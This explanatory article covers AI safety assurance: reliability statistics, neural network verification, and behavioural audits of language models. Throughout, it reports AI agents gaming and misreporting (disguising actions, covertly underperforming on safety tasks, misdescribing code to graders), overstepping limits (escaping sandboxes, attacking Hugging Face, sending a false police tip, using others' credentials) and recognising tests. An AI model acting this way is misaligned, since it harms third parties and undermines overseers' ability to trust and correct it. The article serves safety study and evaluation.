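Two disclosures in 2026 described incidents involving general-purpose models, many of which happened while developers were testing the models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a task, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

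The first messages on the agents' main message board date from 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, started work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July and published its findings on 26 August. Someone assessing the agents' assigned function, which was to attack a given piece of software in an isolated environment, could easily have listed an agent's escape as a hazard, but would have needed more imagination to list hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

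In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted real forms and bypassed restrictions to obtain public data. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* that Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

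In one evaluation, a model doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions were in effect a short hazard list, which prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but omitted submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay unacceptable.

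An earlier group of incidents also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic dates the first to April and began the review that uncovered them on 23 July. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

These delays matter because a safety record includes only the failures that somebody notices. At OpenAI, the agents had also interfered with the record. METR found that an agent had disguised what it was doing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Some of the agents' communication never reached the investigators. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

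### The "proven in use" argument

Engineers sometimes propose to skip analysing a component's internals because it has worked well for years. IEC 61508 allows this under the name "proven in use". The maker must show, from experience with a specific configuration, that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough. The component must also have a clearly restricted function, and the earlier conditions of use must be close to the new ones. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in cars, has a similar provision. Morikawa and Matsubara list this approach among five safety concepts for learned components, and it is the only one they describe as supporting both the development process and the output.

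If nobody can understand the weights, a clean record is an appealing substitute for understanding, but it has to be very long. Braband and Schäbe give a minimum of 300 million failure-free hours for integrity level 4. A fleet of 3,067 cars driving day and night would need about 11 years to accumulate that, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

Software of this kind seldom stays the same for a year. Waymo's 100 million miles came before the August release, which was in wide use only from mid-September. At the time of the Atlanta incident, the new version had driven perhaps two million miles. The older miles would still have been good evidence about the unchanged parts if engineers could have shown that the new prediction method didn't affect them. The priority-vehicle feature, which failed, was one of those unchanged parts.

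The conditions of use have to match as well, and mileage is a poor measure of whether they do. A car that drives all summer meets few school buses. Two further recalls in 2026 concerned other situations that a fleet may rarely meet even over many miles. NHTSA reports that the software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, or enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo sensibly restricted where or when the cars could drive, which limited the danger before engineers had a permanent remedy.

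The operating conditions of a general-purpose model include its users. A model that has answered a billion questions from office workers has little record as an agent with access to a company's servers, and new uses that people discover take it further from the conditions its record covers. An unmodified language model also has no clearly restricted function, so it fails the standard's test however many hours it has been in use.

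Experience could, in principle, help predict the hazards of a narrow network with fixed weights. Suppose an airline has used one for ten years to suggest cruising altitudes, on the same routes and with the same sensors, and has logged every suggestion. That record would be good evidence of how the network will behave over the next year, at least for mistakes common enough to have already appeared.

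### Why a shared record is still useful

Experience is still useful because a single incident can prove that a hazard exists, although millions of uneventful hours can't rule one out. The FAA treats evidence the same way when it lets relevant experience overrule a calculated probability. An incident at another company can also suggest what a developer should look for, even if the developer's own model isn't similar.

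Anthropic, for example, began searching its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The April incidents were already in Anthropic's files, but nobody had recognised them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

Developers can search for a known hazard on a scale that would be impossible with an open-ended search. In September, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company also built, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor is useful even if nobody knows why the model tried to escape.

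A public catalogue of hazards would also help developers who have had no incident of their own, but short news reports are a poor basis for such a catalogue. METR has called for independent investigations that record the model involved, the conditions of the incident, and the safeguards that were active. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy addressed the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

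An entry can cover more faults if it is worded more generally. "Moves off because it thinks it is blocking a school bus" describes the first Waymo fault exactly, and engineers need that detail to correct it. "Moves off before the reason for stopping has ended" also covers the car in Austin that received a wrong answer, and another company could test its own cars for that condition without knowing anything about Waymo's software.

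## Testing and mathematical proof

Once a hazard is on the list, the maker must show that it is rare enough. Engineers can run the network many times and count failures, or try to prove mathematically that a particular failure cannot occur. Each method can produce strong evidence about a small network with a narrow task, but neither comes close to meeting aviation's strictest target for a large network.

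### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every hour of use, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. They therefore need enough hours to satisfy

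(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the requirement is roughly

n ≥ 3/p

| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
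| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Also, 3/p hours of testing is enough only if the system does not fail during that time. If it fails once, the testers need about 4.7/p hours in total. If the developers retrain the network to correct the failure, the count of hours starts again from zero, because the new version has not been tested.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

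In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that someone with no prior knowledge of a system, after observing t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of a further t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion would require observing a billion first.

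Developers can try to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as they correct its failures, but they may still need an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to below 0.1% as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The faults that remain after testing tend to be those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Extrapolation is even riskier with a neural network, because retraining it to correct one mistake can introduce others.

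### Faster tests, prior evidence and lower targets

One reply is to test in simulation, which can run much faster than real time. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu gives one advisory per second, so three billion hours amount to about 10¹³ advisories. A computer that evaluated a billion a second would finish in about three hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. But they pointed out that the main doubt then concerns the test equipment and whatever decides if each answer is correct.

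Those doubts are manageable for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a few numbers describing two aircraft, but much more serious for a network that uses a camera. A simulator has to reproduce glare, rain and dirt on the lens, and a network may behave differently on real images than on simulated ones. The National Academies call this mismatch "sim-to-real shift" and note that developers often have to accept it because real data on rare dangers are hard to collect.

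Another reply is that assessors always know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to count this earlier evidence without exaggerating it. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the developers have met some engineering goal. The method then assumes the worst about everything the assessor left unstated. For example, if the developers missed the goal, it places the true failure rate at the edge of the acceptable range, where testing is least likely to reveal the problem.

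Let g be the failure rate the developers aimed for, p the highest acceptable rate, and θ the assessor's confidence before testing that the system achieves g. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(p − g)n))

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars, taking p to be the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g to be a hundredth of that. The 3/p rule requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10%, 476 million are needed.

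The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from relatively simple safety monitors that contain no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The network itself is a less promising source. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that assessors can sometimes argue that a conventional program may be free of faults, but that failures in learned models are too easy to find for that argument to be credible.

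The method can also carry evidence over to a retrained version, though less than a maker might expect. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles and its maker then retrains the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it still has to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million, more than the original version needed. The requirement can rise because the belief that one version is no worse than another is weaker than the original belief that the developers had met a very strict goal.

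The maker can also ask less of the network. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe an arrangement for cars in which a "doer" proposes each manoeuvre, a "checker" accepts or rejects it, and a "fallback" takes over after a rejection. Suppose the doer proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 100,000. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the doer's, the combined rate is

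10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹

By the 3/p rule, engineers could support these figures with two feasible tests, one in which the doer runs for 30,000 hours without failure and one in which the checker catches all of 300,000 dangerous proposals.

The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Fog, for instance, could cause both a camera network and a checker that relies on the same camera to fail. Testing the two together for a practical length of time would not show whether they fail together too often. A joint failure once in ten million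 hours would be a hundred times too frequent, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

A regulator can also relax the target for the whole system. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call this legitimate, at least early in a system's life, if people openly debate it as a question of acceptable risk. They prefer it to stretching the technical evidence. The standard IEC 61508 illustrates how awkward stretching the evidence can be. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level, but its guidance also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

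### Why tests have to resemble use

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the system will meet in service. Engineers call the probability of each possible input in service the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues use it to define a network's failure probability, which in simplified notation is

P(failure) = Σₓ O(x) × F(x)

O(x) is the probability that input x comes up, and F(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The weights determine F, while O depends on where and how people use the system.

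Suppose a runway-detection network misplaces the runway in 20% of images that show a wet surface in low sun, and in 0.01% of all others. At a dry airport, where one image in a thousand shows those conditions, the network fails on about 0.03% of images. At a rainy coastal airport, where one image in twenty does, it fails on about 1%, more than 30 times as often. Testing at the dry airport, however extensive, would not predict the higher rate unless the testers reported results separately for images with wet surfaces in low sun.

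This is why a statistical argument depends so much on the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is approved to operate. The domain limits which inputs can occur but doesn't fix their proportions. The National Academies add that a system may need a learned component to recognise whether it is inside its domain, and that this component will also make mistakes.

Test results also have to be independent of one another. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so an hour of clear weather is closer to one test than to 36,000. Salako and Muhammad found that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, the assessor's justified confidence rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. An extremely long run without failures starts to look like evidence that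 conditions have stayed easy enough for even a poor network to avoid failure.

The same paper shows that careless record-keeping can make a system look safer than it is. A log may record that a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. In one calculation, a single failure followed a long run without failures. An analysis that ignored the type of failure required about a thousandth as many further successes to restore the assessor's confidence as one that accounted for it. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of further successes would be enough.

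A test that asks each question only once can also overstate how reliable a model will be in repeated use. If a general-purpose model has an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. A hospital that asks the same kind of question all day should care more about that figure than about the 97% from a single-try test.

### Why code coverage says little about a network

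Ordinary code coverage is the share of a program's code that tests have run. A single input runs all of a network's arithmetic, so one test is enough for full coverage. Researchers have therefore proposed measures based on the hidden units instead, such as the number of units that the tests have switched both on and off.

The "exclusive or" network shows how tests with complete coverage can miss an error. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The input (0, 0) leaves both units off, and (1, 1) switches both on, so these two tests achieve complete coverage. The correct output is 0 in both cases. If the output formula is replaced with y = 0, the network still passes both tests with complete coverage but is wrong on the other two inputs.

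The general reason, according to Bensalem and colleagues, is that a hidden unit has no clear meaning, whereas a line of code usually has a purpose that a programmer can state. Running a line of code therefore tests something in particular, but coverage of hidden units may be unrelated to the property the tester cares about. Testing every combination of units on and off would be more thorough, but each added unit can double the number of combinations.

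Measuring coverage of the operating conditions makes more sense. Testers of a landing aid can list kinds of weather, light and runway surface, and check that they have tested each combination. This would have shown them the shortage of wet runways, but the list is only as complete as their knowledge of which conditions matter.

### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate based on sampling. They worry that regulators such as the EU demand safe AI systems without specifying a measurable level of acceptable risk. They argue that benchmark scores cannot fill this gap, citing a finding that slightly rewording harmful requests makes leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

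Their procedure separates a public decision from a technical measurement. In stage one, an authority fixes two quantities:

- δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure;
- ε, the range of variation in the input, such as glare or sensor noise, within which the network must keep behaving correctly.

In stage two, assessors estimate the failure probability by sampling, and the network passes only if an upper bound on the estimate is at most δ. They don't need the weights, so they can easily repeat the test after each update.

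The estimate relies on an existing method called RoMA. Assessors take an image that the network classifies correctly and generate many random variations of it within ε. For each variation, they record the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary, and use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin for sampling error.

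On small ACAS Xu networks, where a computer can calculate the exact answer, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of that answer. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact calculation took hours.

Levy and Perl demonstrate the procedure on an emergency braking system. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The network passes if

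Σᵢ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

where ωᵢ is how often condition i arises. The demonstration is a worked plan with no measured results, and they acknowledge that a full validation would need a real system.

The target looks out of reach for this method. The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average over n images has a probability of at most e^(−2nt²) of being too low by more than t. For 99% confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹, the number of images needed is

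n = ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that processed a billion images a second would need 73 years, and each image would need its own set of variations. The fitted curve also rests on too few samples. On a normal distribution, one-in-a-billion events lie about six standard deviations from the average, but a thousand samples seldom reach much beyond three, so the curve past that point is extrapolated. An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is impressive for a probability near one half but useless for one near 10⁻⁹.

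The certificate is more promising for modest targets. With a margin of one in a hundred, the same formula gives a required sample of about 23,000 images. Requiring developers to publish δ and ε in advance is valuable for any target, because it prevents them from choosing the pass mark after seeing the score.

### How a verifier proves a property

Sampling can show that a failure is rare, but a proof can show that it never happens within a stated range of inputs. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input x do not change the network's answer. For a chosen distance r, it holds if, for every input x′,

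|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for all i ⇒ class(x′) = class(x)

A verifier is a program that attempts the proof by searching for a counterexample, which is an input within the permitted range that gets a different answer. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in that range.

The difficulty comes from the hidden units. A unit that replaces negative values with zero, known as a ReLU, turns an incoming sum z into h = max(0, z). The verifier can split this into two cases:

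- active, where z ≥ 0 and h = z;
- inactive, where z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

Within each case, the unit is linear. Once the verifier has chosen a case for every unit, the whole network is linear, and a standard technique called linear programming can quickly determine whether a counterexample exists. But the number of combinations doubles with each unit. Ten units give 1,024 combinations, and the 300 hidden units of one ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

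The "exclusive or" network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are anywhere between 0 and 1. Write s for x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2. The first unit is always active because s is never negative, so only the second needs splitting:

- If it is inactive, s ≤ 1 and y = s, which is at most 1.
- If it is active, s ≥ 1 and y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is again at most 1.

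The property therefore holds, but it also holds for the version of the network that computes ordinary "or", so this proof would not reveal that someone had installed the wrong weights.

### What verifiers found in ACAS Xu

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) made such proofs practical for networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers could handle. Their algorithm delays splitting. It first looks for a solution to the linear conditions alone, then repairs the units whose values break the max rule, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on each unit's value, which often show that a unit must always be active or always be inactive. After the algorithm had split about 10% of the units, these limits often settled the rest.

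The team tested ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, though most applied to only some of the networks. The table shows a selection.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
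| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a sharp right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a sharp turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a gentle left turn, the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested |

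The first property took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that engineers had already seen in simulation. They planned to correct the disagreement by retraining the network, but retraining changes the weights, so any proofs about that network would have to be repeated.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. For one input, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so. The verifier used rounded arithmetic, which weakens the proofs, and the team left checking the results with exact numbers to future work.

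### Following the aircraft as well as the network

Each of these proofs covers one network at one moment, but a collision develops over many seconds. The aircraft turns in response to the advisory, the turn changes the next inputs, and the system may then switch to a different network. Closed-loop verification analyses this whole cycle.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from situations in which the aircraft are dangerously close and worked backwards to earlier situations that could lead to them. They rounded quantities such as position so that a computer could search all the situations, and they found encounters that the networks do not handle safely.

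In one encounter, the other aircraft is catching up from almost directly behind. The system orders a gentle right turn and then a sharp one, but over eleven seconds the distance shrinks from about 4,200 feet to about 1,800. During that time, control passes between four of the 45 networks, so a proof about any one of them would cover only part of the encounter.

The conditions in this encounter were fairly easy, since the other aircraft held its course and the simulated aircraft obeyed each advisory immediately. The result applies to an early prototype, so it isn't evidence against any version in service. But it shows that engineers can prove sensible properties of each network and still have an unsafe system. Closed-loop analysis is also limited, because it relies on a mathematical model of how aircraft move. As Littlewood and Strigini observed, a proof applies to a formal description of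 a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

### Large networks and properties nobody can write down

ACAS Xu is tiny by current standards. In 2025, the National Academies reported that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks and that engineers therefore have to rely on testing. Bensalem and colleagues describe a trade-off in which some verifiers handle only small networks, while others let only a few inputs vary. Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand units, but they take that figure from the 2017 work on ACAS Xu, so it probably understates what newer verifiers can do. Verification is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Better verifiers can avoid many of the splits, as Katz and colleagues did, but they aren't guaranteed to avoid enough of them to be fast every time.

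The other obstacle is that the property to be proved must be stated mathematically. More computing power would not solve this. Engineers can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as a condition on distances and angles. But as the National Academies point out, nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this picture" as a condition on pixels. A formula for "this answer is honest" in a language model is at least as hard to imagine.

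Researchers who verify image networks usually settle for proving robustness, because it can be defined without specifying what the picture shows. Robustness is a weak substitute for correctness because it only requires the answer to stay the same when the pixels change. A network that always answers "no runway" is perfectly robust. The proofs also cover only small or very regular changes to the pixels. Glare from standing water changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, well beyond what most of these proofs cover.

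### Hazards that nobody has stated

A tester needs a rule for what counts as a failure and a verifier needs a formula, but an unlisted hazard has neither. For example, if a landing aid loses the runway lights in one video frame out of every hundred, the marker on the pilot's display flickers throughout the descent. A test that scored each frame separately would report 99% accuracy, the same as if all the missed frames had come in one brief stretch at a safe height. A robustness proof about a single frame would not cover the flicker either.

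Testing has an advantage over proof because a person who watches the display for a few minutes may notice a failure nobody had listed. That advantage shrinks as tests grow to the size the strictest targets require, because nobody can watch three billion simulated hours. A program scores them instead, and it counts only the failures somebody has defined.

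## Behavioural evaluation of general-purpose models

Because a general-purpose model can finish its task and still do harm on the way, developers don't only check its finished work. They also observe what it does in chosen situations and judge from that how it tends to act. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the reason for working from samples: nobody can put a model in every environment it might meet, so developers have to rely on proxies. (Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developers intend.)

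### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Evaluators test whether a model can write a working computer virus by telling it to write one, giving it good tools and many attempts, and looking at its best result. To test whether it will delete a colleague's files to finish a job, they have to set up a job in which deleting the files would help, without telling the model to delete them, and count how often it does.

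Serious harm usually requires both the capability to cause it and the propensity to do so. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that a model deceives when its training has rewarded deception, it is able to deceive, and a situation triggers the behaviour. Because the behaviour depends on a trigger, a propensity is a rate for a particular set of situations, and the rate can be very different for another set.

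Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as its best-aligned so far and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card (a developer's published report on testing a new model). Both can be true because if a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

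A test that measures only ability can miss a model's propensities. OpenAI's researchers noticed that during safety research, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks and scored the results against a hidden checklist. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model completed about 16% of the items when the researchers presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. Either score alone would have looked like an ordinary measure of ability. The researchers have no evidence that the model held back strategically. One of them, Marcus Williams, thinks it may treat such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

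### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, hands most of the work of a behavioural audit to language models. One model is the target, another is the auditor and a third is the judge. An audit has four steps:

1. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. For example, the target keeps a clinic's appointment records, some records turn out to be missing, and the auditor should see whether the target tells anyone.
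2. The auditor plays everyone and everything except the target. It writes the target's standing instructions, sends messages as the clinic's staff, invents a tool for searching the records and makes up what the tool returns. This can go on for many turns.
3. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on several scales, for qualities such as honesty.
4. People read the transcripts that the judge flagged as risky, as SiliconANGLE (2025) describes, and then revise the scenarios for another round.

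Anthropic also lets the auditor roll a conversation back to an earlier point or write the opening of the target's reply itself. If the target reports the missing records at once, the auditor can go back and add a manager who needs a complete file by noon. This makes an audit good at finding rare behaviour but poor at measuring how rare it is. If a model hides the gap in 2% of attempts, an auditor that tries 50 times will see this at least once with a probability of

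1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

In that case, the auditor could produce the behaviour in about two thirds of such scenarios, but this would be far from the rate in ordinary use.

Petri's first trial covered 14 leading models and found problems such as deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It includes more than 170 scenarios. Anthropic's own audits are larger. The method it used for Mythos Preview, summarised in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, has about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, runs 2,300 sessions for each model and scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

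Petri covers many behaviours in little depth, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, examines a single behaviour more closely. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has linked the two tools. An auditor could use Petri to discover that a model sometimes hides the fact that records are missing, and then use Bloom to study when it does so.

OpenAI has its own auditor agents, which can change the task and the environment as well as the conversation. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's standard tests, the company builds a fixed test for it. Fixed tests make models easier to compare, because an auditor that adapts to its target tests each model differently.

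### Mistakes by judges and by the people who check them

The judge's errors matter a good deal because its output determines which transcripts people see. Suppose 10 of 2,300 transcripts contain misconduct, and the judge catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then receive nine real cases and about 23 false alarms, which they can sort out by reading. The tenth case is among the 2,268 transcripts the judge passed. If people also read a random 100 of those, they have less than a 5% chance of finding it.

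If people check only the transcripts that the judge flagged, their agreement with the judge doesn't measure how many cases it missed. To measure agreement properly, people have to score a mixture of flagged and unflagged transcripts without seeing the judge's scores. They also need to fix the cut-off in advance, since Gupta and colleagues found that measured misalignment depends heavily on the grader and the cut-off.

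Anthropic uses its own models as judges, and these might favour other Claude models, so its researchers tested whether judges rated a transcript more favourably if they believed Claude had written it. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and clearer favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about one kind of bias, but a judge could still share a target's blind spots without knowing who wrote the transcript.

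Human reviewers can also fail, by overruling a correct automatic grader when they read only the model's explanation of its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. The automatic graders flagged some solutions, but the model explained them so convincingly that peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference was material.

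### What the system cards of late 2026 report

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes section headings from the system card, and these indicate the range of tests. Besides the automated audit, they include cheating during training, impossible tasks, publishing harmful code in public software libraries, honesty, and escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model.

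For the sandbox test, Anthropic deliberately weakened the isolation and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Went outside the sandbox |
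|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% within one line of models is large, though 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. The fall may mean that they have become less inclined to break out, or better at recognising a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing also on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing.

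Audit results have improved unevenly. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date by this measure. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour. It also raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents outside the audit.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes passages from the system card in which OpenAI reports similarly mixed results for the two models. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz considers similar scores a step backwards, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time and the challenge is likely to get harder.

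Scores from tests run outside the companies depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models game a score instead of doing the task, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. On the cheating benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Both results can be correct, because models have different opportunities to cheat on each benchmark. A certifier who saw only one of them would misjudge how the models compare.

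### Models that recognise a test

The main objection to all these results is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it seems to grow as a by-product of training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which awareness rose even though researchers had first removed every example that mentioned being tested.

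The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies six OpenAI models in a test of whether agents respect warnings, and compares the test with similar situations in real programming work. But these counts are hard to interpret. Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributes this mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

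Anthropic also checks whether a model is aware of being tested without saying so. An investigator model reviews each transcript using tools that read the target's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the target was internally aware of a test and that this awareness was connected to something it chose to do. cheema (2026) collected the rates in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

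| What researchers measured | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness voiced in a safety test | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% of runs |
| Awareness voiced in comparable real use | The same six | 4.6% to 23.5% of runs |
| Internal awareness linked to a choice, in audit transcripts | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| The same | Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | 36%, 35% and 32% |

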